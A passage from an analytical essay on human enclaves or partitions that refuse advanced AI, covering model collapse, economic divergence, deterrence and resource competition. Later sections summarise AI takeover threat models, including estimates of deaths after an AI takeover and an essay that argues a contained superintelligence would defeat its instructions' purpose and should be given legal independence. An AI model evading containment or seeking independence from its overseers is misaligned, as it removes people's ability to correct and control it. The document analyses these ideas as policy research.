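However, people learn much of what they know about a technology by buying it or reading about it, and companies will still want to sell their products and boast about them. Copying could also speed up where the copiers have good AI of their own. That would help a rival country but not an enclave, whose engineers have refused the tool that would let them keep up. For now, people still run the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant, so they could tell outsiders about it.

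### What machines would lose without people

An enclave would hide very little from AI systems, since billions of people outside it would still talk to them, but a partition would cut the systems off from everyone. Would that leave the systems worse off?

One possible loss is training data. Shumailov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The text got steadily worse, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

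When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare subjects disappear first. If one sentence in 1,000 concerns some unusual subject, a random sample of 1,000 sentences will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained on that sample can't learn about the subject, and neither can any later model.

The collapse in that experiment depended on throwing away most or all of the human text, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed that AI will always need people. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens if each generation adds its output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times its original level. They found the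 same contrast in language models.

Later work has complicated both positions. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. Filtering also helps where a program can check the output, as Lean does for proofs, because developers can discard what fails and train on the rest.

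Old human text is enough to prevent the worst of this, so machines in a partition may not need people for new data. They could keep a copy of everything people wrote before the separation and continue developing. They would not get new human slang or novels, but there is no evidence that their mathematics or engineering would suffer.

A machine cannot learn what people want now from an archive. In 1996 Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought same-sex marriages should be legally valid, and in 2023 it found 71%. A machine with only the 1996 answers would have been badly wrong within a generation, and it could not have discovered the mistake from its records. Even where opinions hold steady, an archive may not cover new situations. People who agreed to a partition might never have said whether they would mind an orbiting mirror that brightened their nights, because nobody had thought of building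 one.

Machines with no interest in human welfare would lose nothing they value if their picture of people went out of date. People would bear the loss, and it would be greatest if the machines meant well, because they would then act confidently on wishes that people no longer have. Chiang's metahumans likewise needed no ill will to make their oversight about the upgrade therapy. If the machines could not see into human territory, they would also have to guess whether people there were secretly building a rival AI, and a cautious machine might assume that they were.

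### A narrow window

Both sides could keep some contact through a few chosen people. The district might send observers to laboratories across the border, employ translators to explain new results, or support a small group of researchers who worked on AI so that nobody else had to. Anthropic has said it will host outside evaluators as part of its commitment to slow down, and a treaty could give people from an enclave similar roles.

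Cohen and Levinthal call such people gatekeepers and have two doubts about relying on them. When a field changes quickly and unpredictably, a small central group may not know who needs which piece of news, so an organisation does better to expose many of its members to the outside. Gatekeepers can also explain things only to people who already have some background, so the council, the doctors and the teachers would all need to know roughly how AI works. A school could teach much of this with pencil and paper and a few toy programs, and the rule against advanced AI need not forbid that.

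The corps would probably have to keep growing. Cohen and Levinthal expect a faster field to need a larger staff to follow it. If 20 people can keep up today, the pace doubles every year and the staff has to grow in proportion, the district would need 640 people after five years and over 20,000, a tenth of its population, after ten. METR found only one doubling, which may not repeat, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. The observers could avoid this growth by using AI to read and summarise for them, but they would then be like the scientists who watched the Gobi collider with an instrument made by the collider's builders.

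Reports from several competing companies would be safer than reports from one, as the shogunate's reliance on the Dutch showed. The district could also rotate its observers, bringing them home after a few years to teach others. Japanese companies similarly moved research staff through manufacturing and marketing, often for several years, because a short visit taught too little. Some observers would not come back. Those who did would have lived with AI longer than anyone else in the district, so their neighbours might reasonably question their loyalty.

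Machines could more easily find out what people think. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share who would answer yes to a question to within about three percentage points, however large the population. A few thousand volunteers could keep the machines fairly up to date on what people want, if they were replaced often enough that talking to machines did not change their views too much. People would need more access to the machines as AI advanced, but the machines would not need more access to people.

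An enclave is still an enclave if its observers only read papers and interview engineers. If the observers use AI across the border, the school and the clinic can still run without it, and residents who came for the school may see no problem. Residents who came to avoid depending on AI have more reason to object, because their council would be making its most important decisions on the advice of people who could not do their jobs without AI. In a partition, permanent observers, volunteer panels and translators on both sides would amount to shared institutions, and running them together would be a small degree of integration.

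## The growing gap in power

Observers could warn the isolated side that its neighbour had become dangerous, but they couldn't give it the means to respond. Those means come mostly from wealth and technology, and both would be growing faster outside. The residents of an enclave may have accepted a lower income so they could live the way they want. A gap in power is harder to accept, because people outside would decide how to use their advantage.

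### When a society is free to refuse

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, set out a theory of when societies can reject a technology. The theory, which he called military–economic adaptationism, holds that a group can ignore a useful new technology as long as nobody else gains much of an advantage by using it. Once another group does, the rest come under pressure to adopt it, because otherwise they gradually lose resources to those who have. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dafoe recalled a saying that technology merely opens a door, but said that military and economic competition "forces us through".

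A society's freedom to refuse therefore depends on how strongly others compete with it. Behind an ocean, or during a long peace, people can keep up an expensive way of life for generations. Dafoe's main example is the forced opening of Japan, whose choice lasted only until Western countries decided to end it. He also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, and switched to a national grid when the cost of doing without one became too high. (Dafoe dates the switch to the Second World War, but Parliament ordered the grid in 1926, so cost may have been enough without another war.)

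Governments often adapt before they lose a war. Officials imagine a defeat and buy the weapon that would prevent it. Dafoe compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash a plane to learn that the wing fails. But governments don't always manage to adapt. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Qing China failed to modernise its state when Meiji Japan succeeded.

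Dafoe's theory is hard to prove wrong. If a society refuses a technology and survives, a supporter can say that competition was weak or that the society will fail later. To learn anything about a particular enclave, one has to estimate how quickly its neighbours' advantage would grow.

### From growth to force

Take two economies of equal size, one growing at 18% a year, as in Latham-Proença's case of full automation, and the other at 2%. After $t$ years the first is larger by a factor of

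$$\left(\frac{1.18}{1.02}\right)^{t}$$

which is about 18 after 20 years. After about 27 years the factor reaches 50, and 2% of the outside's output then equals everything the isolated side produces. Many governments spend about that share of national income on their armed forces in peacetime. The outside could by then match all the isolated side's farms, hospitals and factories out of an ordinary defence budget, without being hostile or making any special effort.

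The wait depends heavily on the growth rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper from the Council of Economic Advisers, cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate of 45% annual growth if AI could do every human task. At the low end, AI might add only half a percentage point to the growth rate.

| Outside growth per year | Outside's lead after 20 years | Years until 2% of outside output equals all the isolated side's output |
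|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.1-fold | 800 |
| 7.7% | 3-fold | 72 |
| 18% | 18-fold | 27 |
| 45% | 1,100-fold | 11 |

These figures assume that fast growth starts at once. In Latham-Proença's model, growth takes 15 years to reach 18%, so the third row would take about 33 years from the start of the transition. The figures also assume that the two sides start out equal, but the world outside an enclave would be much larger from the beginning. If it were ten times as large, the 27 years would shrink to 11. The mountain district of 200,000 people was past this point before computers existed, and it has always relied on the country around it for defence. The calculation matters more for an enclave the size of a country, or for a partition.

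Western countries were on average 90% richer than other countries two hundred years ago and 750% richer by 2000, according to *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (Comin, 2014). A difference in growth of only about 0.8 percentage points a year was enough to widen the gap that much, and during those two centuries European countries ruled much of Asia and Africa. If one side grew at 18% a year and the other at 2%, the gap would widen as much in about ten years.

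The White House paper asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, but it doesn't really answer. It collects forecasts that AI will raise GDP by anything from 1% to more than 45%, and it leaves AGI mostly outside its scope. It does show that computing capacity and investment are very uneven. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, by an estimate based on a sample of the world's machines, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China, which came second. Even so, countries that want AI have so far been able to follow the leader quite closely. Seven countries had a model among the top 200, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the American frontier. The paper is partly an argument for the Trump administration's policies, so one would expect it to stress America's lead, which makes its finding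 of a small gap between models more credible.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A large enough lead in growth might make conquest unnecessary. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether growth alone could give the leading AI country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. He says he holds his conclusions lightly.

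When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks AGI could change this. If machines can do both mental and physical work, an economy can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, and growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the curve

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start and $k$ sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the growth rate is $kY$, so it doubles whenever output doubles. Suppose that $k$ is 0.02, that the leader starts with an output of 2, and that a smaller country starts with 1. At first they grow at 4% and 2% a year. The last column adds a country that refuses AI and grows at a steady 2%.

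| Year | Leader | Smaller country with AI | Country that refuses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.61 |
| 24.75 | 200 | 1.98 | 1.63 |

By the last row, the leader produces 98% of the three's combined output. The formula gives infinite output in year 25, which is impossible in a real economy, so the curve can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. His argument requires output to double every couple of years, and he thinks machines could eventually double it in weeks.

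In this simple version, the smaller country with AI does barely better than the one that refuses it. Trade and copying between countries would change this result, and most of Davidson's essay is about how much.

Trade matters because countries that trade extensively grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader would need more than half of world output before it could do without everyone else. Davidson thinks AI might raise the American share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would give America about 70%. (This figure makes sense if one multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total. Multiplying the share itself would give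 200%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Even a country with more than half of world output couldn't make everything it needs. If it stopped trading, it would have to reinvent technology such as the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would then be unchanged, and with output doubling every year or faster, the leader would recover quickly. It could also cut its trade ties gradually, or get better terms by threatening to cut them.

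Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. Companies in the leading country would want to sell abroad, and foreign engineers could take apart whatever they bought. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. He therefore expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories, so the new robots would be in Germany from the start. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make and accept a lower national income. He thinks a small group that had seized power, or an alliance trying to leave authoritarian countries behind, might do that.

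Members of a winning bloc might also worry that they could be left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal players can leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway. He concludes that the leader in AI, whether America or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not consider military action, including the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

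### What changes when the weaker side refuses

Davidson's objections mostly offer hope to countries that want AI but have less of it than the leader. An enclave that refused AI would lose most of this protection. The leader would have to police its own exporters to keep its technology out of Germany, but it wouldn't have to do anything to keep it out of the enclave. A factory worker there who followed an American AI's instructions would be breaking the enclave's rules. The worry about precedent is also weaker, since leaving behind people who asked for it doesn't threaten allies who didn't.

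One can see how much copying matters by adding it to the arithmetic. Suppose that the outside would grow 16 percentage points a year faster than the isolated side, but that copying closes a fraction $d$ of the gap each year, with the gap measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies. The gap stops widening when the outside is ahead by a factor of

$$e^{0.16/d}$$

If an enclave closes 10% of the gap each year by copying, the outside world ends up about 5 times richer. At 5% it ends up about 25 times richer, and at 1% almost 9 million times, which is effectively no limit. An enclave that accepted AI-designed medicines and materials would still be doing some copying. Defence would probably be the hardest area, because the products it needed, such as drones that find their own targets or programs that repair security holes, would themselves contain AI.

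Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued for years that rivals will not keep up with a leading AI project by copying it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that one project could pull decisively ahead even if AI progress sped up gradually. He later asked, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, why nobody had done so during the Industrial Revolution. He answered that spies and imitators then had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas one company could keep its AI discoveries secret for the few months or years that mattered. Secrecy might lose the company sales, however, and a rival that sold more freely could then overtake it.

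Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about this in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong. They disagreed mainly about whether the copiers would have good AI of their own. An enclave's engineers would not have such AI.

Kokotajlo also suggests that a lead of 20 years in military technology, or at most 40, has arguably been enough over the past century for a small country to beat a large one. If the outside advances $n$ times as fast as the isolated side, after $t$ years it is ahead by $(n-1)t$ years of the isolated side's progress. A 40-year lead takes ten years to build at five times the pace, and about five months at a hundred times. Kokotajlo's threshold is a guess, and better technology hasn't always decided wars. The United States had better technology in Vietnam and Afghanistan but withdrew from both wars. It withdrew largely because of the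 deaths and the expense, though, and an army of machines would put far fewer of its own side's lives at risk.

### Bargaining without frontier AI

The isolated side would also have less to bargain with, even if nobody threatened it. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht writes about the 193 countries that have no company building frontier AI, the most capable current models. He assumes that AI keeps improving quickly and that American companies take most of the gains. A country could then opt out, protect its industries and keep producing the goods of 2026. As in Latham-Proença's model, its people would keep getting richer while falling behind. But they would have less and less that anyone else needed, and therefore little say in how more powerful countries treated them.

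Leicht thinks such a life seems acceptable only because people fail to imagine how extraordinary life at the centre could be. Many residents of an enclave would disagree, since they chose it knowing that others would be richer. They would find it harder to dismiss his point about competition between AI systems. In hacking, for instance, no fixed level of defence is good enough, because the level an enclave needs depends on the AI its attackers have.

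An isolated enclave could not easily open up later. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered their industries for a time and then entered world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they would compete with. An enclave would be growing more slowly than the outside world, so the longer it waited, the greater the shock of opening up would be.

Leicht's account of 2026 contains an argument for isolation. When Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April, it gave access only to a limited group, which included no firms or governments outside the United States. The US government objected when the company wanted to expand access. Later, the Trump administration used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, in effect cutting off the whole world's access to Claude Fable 5. A country whose hospitals and offices relied on that model would have been in trouble immediately,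 while an enclave would hardly have been affected. Dependence on somebody else's AI is also a weakness, and a government could reasonably fear it more than slow decline.

Leicht recommends that countries deal with that danger by making themselves useful to the AI industry. They could host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models, or strengthen their control over the supply of something scarce, as the Netherlands can with ASML's machines and South Korea with memory chips. An enclave might follow part of this advice, since renting out land and selling electricity don't require anyone to use AI. But its income would then come from the technology it had rejected, which some residents would find intolerable. And if its advantage was a product that was hard to make, engineers elsewhere would be using AI to find a substitute.

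### How a weaker side might survive

A large gap in economic output is evidently not enough to end a country's independence. The American economy is roughly 300 times the size of Costa Rica's, a much larger gap than the 50-fold one calculated above. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, yet nobody expects the United States to invade.

Other countries' habits and interests protect Costa Rica. Governments mostly accept that borders should not change by force, they have allies and rivals who might object, and their voters can punish them for a pointless war. Small states without such help do badly. Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in August 1990, and Kuwait recovered its independence because a coalition led by the United States fought for it. An enclave might count on the same restraint if people still govern the world outside, but in a partition it would have to hope that the machines had adopted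 that restraint too. Small countries today also buy modern weapons and train with their allies, whereas an enclave that refused AI would be a poor partner for an army that relied on AI.

A country that doesn't trust its neighbours' restraint could keep nuclear weapons. The American economy is perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet fear of a nuclear strike gives Washington a strong reason not to invade. Engineers built thousands of warheads and the missiles to carry them before anyone had a useful AI system, so an enclave could maintain an arsenal without breaking its own rules on AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, said that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, doesn't seem to choose its technologies out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly, but said that the fear of falling behind an adversary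 still influences domestic politics.

Deterrence works as long as the weaker side's weapons can survive a first strike and reach their targets. Suppose it has 100 warheads, each with an independent chance $s$ of doing so. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-s)^{100}$$

If $s$ is 5%, this is over 99%, and few governments would take the risk. If $s$ falls to 0.1%, it is under 10%. The weaker side needn't match its neighbour's wealth, but it must keep $s$ from collapsing. A more advanced neighbour could lower $s$ in several ways, such as shooting down missiles or breaking into the systems that launch them. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe warned that more sensors and better image analysis could reveal most of the missile submarines that countries rely on to deter attack. Without using AI itself, the enclave would have to judge how far its deterrent had weakened,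 and it might still trust that deterrent years after the outside had found a way to defeat it.

Deterrence also requires that the other side have something to lose. Software can keep copies of itself in many places, but it still depends on power stations and chip factories, which a missile can hit. Deterrence might therefore work on machines too, though less well as they spread out. It would do nothing against pressure short of war, because no government would launch missiles over a loss of exports or being outbid for copper.

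Perhaps the outside world would never attack, because an invasion would not be worth the effort. Once the isolated side produces only 2% as much as its neighbour, a neighbour growing at 18% a year could add as much output in about six weeks as it would gain by taking over the entire country.

This argument holds if the outside wants output, but it might want the land itself, which keeps its value when the people living there fall behind. An attack would also get easier as the outside's weapons improved, so even a small gain might be tempting. For the argument to hold, the outside would also have to believe that the isolated side was harmless and wasn't secretly building its own AI system. The isolated side could let foreign inspectors into its laboratories to show that it wasn't building one. It could hardly let them inspect its missile submarines, which are useful only while nobody can find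 them, and a country that kept such submarines wouldn't be harmless anyway.

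## Whether machines would leave humans their land and energy

Under a partition, people could lose their territory without being invaded. A growing machine economy might use more and more of the sunlight, water and metal that people depend on, much as a city can drain a farming valley's rivers even if its residents mean the farmers no harm. The main hope is that machines would need different resources than people do and go elsewhere to get them.

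### The case for a peaceful separation

A 2025 LessWrong essay, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that humans and machines would separate on their own. It treats an economy as a set of regions joined by trade. Superintelligent machines would trade mostly with one another, too fast for people to take part. The essay gives the goods they would trade nonsense names such as "hyperwaffles", because people could no more understand them than a medieval peasant could understand blockchain mining. The machines would move to places that suit computers, such as orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids. People would go back to farming, crafts, care work and art, and their descendants might feel as if superintelligence had never happened.

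In this account, the danger comes from a government forcing a superintelligence to keep working in the human economy, where it would compete for the resources people need. The machine might obey the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose, and the author thinks no containment would hold forever. A breakout would be more violent than an early departure, because the machine would have learned to see people as enemies. The essay therefore recommends giving superintelligence legal independence, agreeing not to interfere with it, and building supply chains for essentials that don't depend on it.

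The essay gives a plausible reason why machines might lose interest in human markets, but machines with strange products may still need ordinary inputs. Bitcoin mining, whose product would baffle a peasant, uses as much electricity as a medium-sized country. One commenter objected similarly that people's higher aims have so far required enormous amounts of farming and mining. The author replied that Earth is only 0.0003% of the Solar System's mass, so it need only be slightly harder to take apart than the rest for machines to leave it alone. However, nearly all of that mass is the Sun. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the whole asteroid belt has about 3% of the mass of the Moon. Lifting material off asteroids takes very little energy, but a machine on Earth has to get to them first.

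Another commenter asked how people would survive while a new superintelligence was still working out what it needed. The author agreed that the transition "would be extremely dangerous" and advised against building superintelligence at all. The author still considers the theory useful because, in their view, somebody will almost certainly build one by accident.

The author also listed conditions under which separation would fail, including the machine running short of resources before it finds alternatives. That seems likely, since the first superintelligence would presumably start in data centres on Earth and draw on the same power grid that people use. People would also have to promise not to build a second superintelligence to serve them, because the first might treat it as a rival. Separation would then require a permanent ban on superintelligence on the human side.

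### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the size of the Solar System is no protection. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines machines building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that catches all of the Sun's light. To keep Earth lit, they would have to leave a hole in it. If Earth's radius is $R$ and its distance from the Sun is $d$, the hole would cost them this share of the Sun's output:

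$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of $170 billion, then the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it just because he can. Machines would likewise need a reason to leave humans the sunlight that reaches Earth, even if they could easily do without it.

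Keeping people alive would take far less energy than letting sunlight through to Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky uses this figure to argue that the size of the Solar System matters little compared with whether the machines care about people. Machines that cared could look after everyone in a much smaller system, but even a much larger one wouldn't stop indifferent machines from taking all the energy.

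Yudkowsky expects companies to build machines that would want all of the Sun's light. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that cure diseases and make money, so they train them to keep trying when a problem is hard. A single ambitious machine could also be enough to deprive humans of their land and energy. With 20 independent systems, each 90% likely to be content with a modest share, the chance that all are content is only about 12%. The contented systems might restrain the ambitious ones, but they would need both the power and a reason to do so.

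The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair, because he is being asked for a gift, while people already have their sunlight. Many people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't steal $77 from them. But people refrain from stealing because they care about others, respect a rule or fear the police, and machines would leave humans their sunlight only if they had a similar reason.

### Would slight concern be enough?

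Machines that cared about people even slightly might leave them alone, because doing so would barely slow the machines down. Ryan Greenblatt considers this possibility in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He assumes that AI systems with aims their developers never intended have already seized all power, which is a worse starting point than an agreed partition. Even then, he thinks keeping everyone alive would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month. For machines that planned to use the resources of space for ten billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time.

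Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that an AI system with preferences as messy as people's could easily end up with some small wish to spare the civilisation that made it. A trillionth of everything humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on many other causes that bring them no benefit. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

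Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the machines would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care about people directly, or they might expect a reward from someone else who does, such as an alien civilisation they meet later. But he thinks there is a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The machines might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed expensive. They might be racing one another, so that any machine that stopped to spare people fell behind. Or they might simply never get round to it, as human organisations rarely get round to their least important goals. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

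$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

or roughly 70%. After allowing for stronger motives, deaths during the takeover itself and machines that actively want to harm people, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. On average, it would kill about half of the people then alive.

One commenter accepted most of this reasoning but gave only a 10 to 15% chance that the machines would care even a little. Replacing 85% with 15% reduces the 68% to 12%. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how AI systems come to have preferences, and experiments on today's models can't settle it for superintelligence.

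Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that if an AI cared slightly about humans, its concern would probably take the wrong form. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that AI systems will not care "in the way that matters". Niceness isn't a single scale, so an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't 95% of the way to giving people a good future. Its preferences might be best satisfied by something only loosely based on people, much as humans are fond of dogs but have bred some that can hardly breathe.

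Christiano replies that someone who wants to help another creature will usually notice if it objects to the help. This is a fair answer for the worst cases, because a wish not to die is easy to understand. It is less reassuring for a partition, which is supposed to leave people their own territory and economy. Greenblatt points out that a machine with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep them alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks that preserving Earth would also take less than a billionth of the machines' resources, but more than the shelter would. Machines that cared only about human survival would have no reason to use the extra resources.

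### What comparative advantage guarantees

If the machines didn't care about people, people might still be able to trade with them, even if people were much weaker. AI Impacts' *We don’t trade with ants* lists services that people would gladly trade with ants for, such as cleaning narrow pipes and chasing other insects off crops. We can't make these trades because we can't tell ants what we want, whereas people and machines could talk to each other.

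Economists have a stronger argument, the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 20 chairs or write 100 reports, while a person can make one chair or write one report. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person trades the machine a chair for three reports, both are better off. She gets three reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine gives up three reports for a chair instead of five.

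The principle doesn't guarantee that she can live on what she earns. If an hour of machine time costs $1, a machine can make a chair for five cents, so nobody will pay her more than that for one. At one chair an hour, she has 50 cents after ten hours of work. She has gained from trade, since writing reports for those ten hours would have earned her ten cents, but she can't buy dinner. Her wage depends on how scarce the machines are. If they were scarce enough that an hour of machine time cost $400, she could earn up to $20 an hour for the same work.

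*Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange with an economics blogger, discusses when machines would stay scarce enough to leave work for people. If chip factories can make only so many chips, the machines will be busy with their most valuable work, and people can do the rest. But the machines' owners would want to build more factories. Once energy is the only limit, a person's food and heating use energy that could run another machine. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping so many of them.

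Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how fixed resources would hold wages down. Let output be

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour (including machines that can do any human job), $K$ is other capital and $W$ is land, which nobody can make more of. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of $n$, the wage changes by a factor of $n^{-c}$. With $c$ at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages in half unless technology improves at the same time.

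Barnett thinks improving technology could raise wages for many years, but it can't improve for ever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what a worker needed to survive, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. Machines that need less to keep running would remove this floor. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance that they will within a century. In Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, adding a fixed resource to a fully automating economy also ensures that wages eventually fall to what a unit of capital earns.

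These models assume that people keep whatever they don't sell. As *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't rule out the stronger party doing even better by taking everything. European colonists, for example, traded with Native Americans for generations and also took their land.

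### Trading among ourselves

People who can't sell anything to the machines could still sell to one another. *Wages under superintelligence* predicts that superintelligence would outbid people for tools and machinery, leaving them to earn what they can with their bare hands. A commenter objected that the Amish and others already run their own economies and could continue to. By this reasoning, a baker and a carpenter who could make a living from each other's work before the machines arrived could still do so afterwards.

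The economist Pascual Restrepo turns this objection into a proof. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what would happen if a small share $n$ of workers left the AI economy for a "no-AGI zone" and produced things in the old way. Let $W_0$ be everyone's total wages before AGI and $W_t$ their total wages afterwards. The zone would produce $nW_0$, and the AI economy would lose the $nW_t$ that those workers had been adding to it. In a perfectly competitive market, output is already as high as any rearrangement of workers could make it, so the move can't raise it. It follows that

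$$W_t \ge W_0$$

and workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before. Individual workers could still lose a great deal. The proof also assumes that a small zone can copy the whole economy in miniature, which a district of 200,000 people could not do with a chip factory or a medical school.

Restrepo acknowledges a more serious limitation. His proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete for them with the AI economy, and the argument fails. He expects AI to help by expanding the supply of both. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek is more worried, suggesting that housing, energy and food may become expensive compared with computers, robots and human labour.

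Imagine a community that refuses AI and spends a tenth of its income on energy from outside. Its income grows by 2% a year, while outside demand pushes the price of energy up by 18% a year. If it keeps using the same amount of energy, that energy takes up its whole income after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1.18/1.02)} \approx 16 \text{ years}$$

The table starts with an income of 100 and compares this community with one that has the same income from work but owns enough dams and wind farms to supply itself. It leaves out the cost of upkeep.

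| Year | Income from work | Market value of the energy used | Left over if the community buys its energy | Left over if it owns its energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 23 | 88 | 110 |
| 10 | 122 | 52 | 70 | 122 |
| 15 | 135 | 120 | 15 | 135 |
| 16 | 137 | 141 | −4 | 137 |

The buyers hardly notice for the first five years but are ruined by the sixteenth. Cutting their energy use by 5% a year would delay this only until about year 24. The owners pay nothing extra, and if their dams produced twice what they needed, they could sell the surplus in year 16 for more than they earned from all their work. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, the total income people receive from work and from owning land and energy rises even if those resources stay scarce.

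Energy prices would probably rise by less than 18% a year, at least at first. That rate matches the growth of a fully automated economy, but energy prices would rise that fast only if supply hardly grew, and machines can build power stations. The supply of land is harder to increase, so the 18% estimate may fit farmland and building plots better.

A community that owned its land would still have to avoid selling it. A plot worth $100,000 today would be worth $1.4 million after 16 years of 18% annual growth, and many families would take the money and move. If 3% of the land changed hands each year, outsiders would own more than half of it within 25 years. The community could prevent this by holding the land in common and forbidding sales, but each member would then give up a fortune. They would also need someone to enforce their title against a much stronger buyer.

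Owning land would not protect humans from pollution or heat produced elsewhere. Christiano considers the by-products of rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use on Earth grew by 18% a year, it would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in about 39 years and warm the planet by roughly 6°C, on top of any greenhouse effect. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But if the machines used nuclear power or energy beamed down from orbit, their waste heat could make the human side of the border unlivable.

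### Mars and beyond

Elon Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at a conference in 2012, according to Isaacson (2023) in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. In a *New York Times* account repeated by Gizmodo, Musk said that a colony on Mars would let people escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk apparently had no reply, and he later invested in DeepMind.

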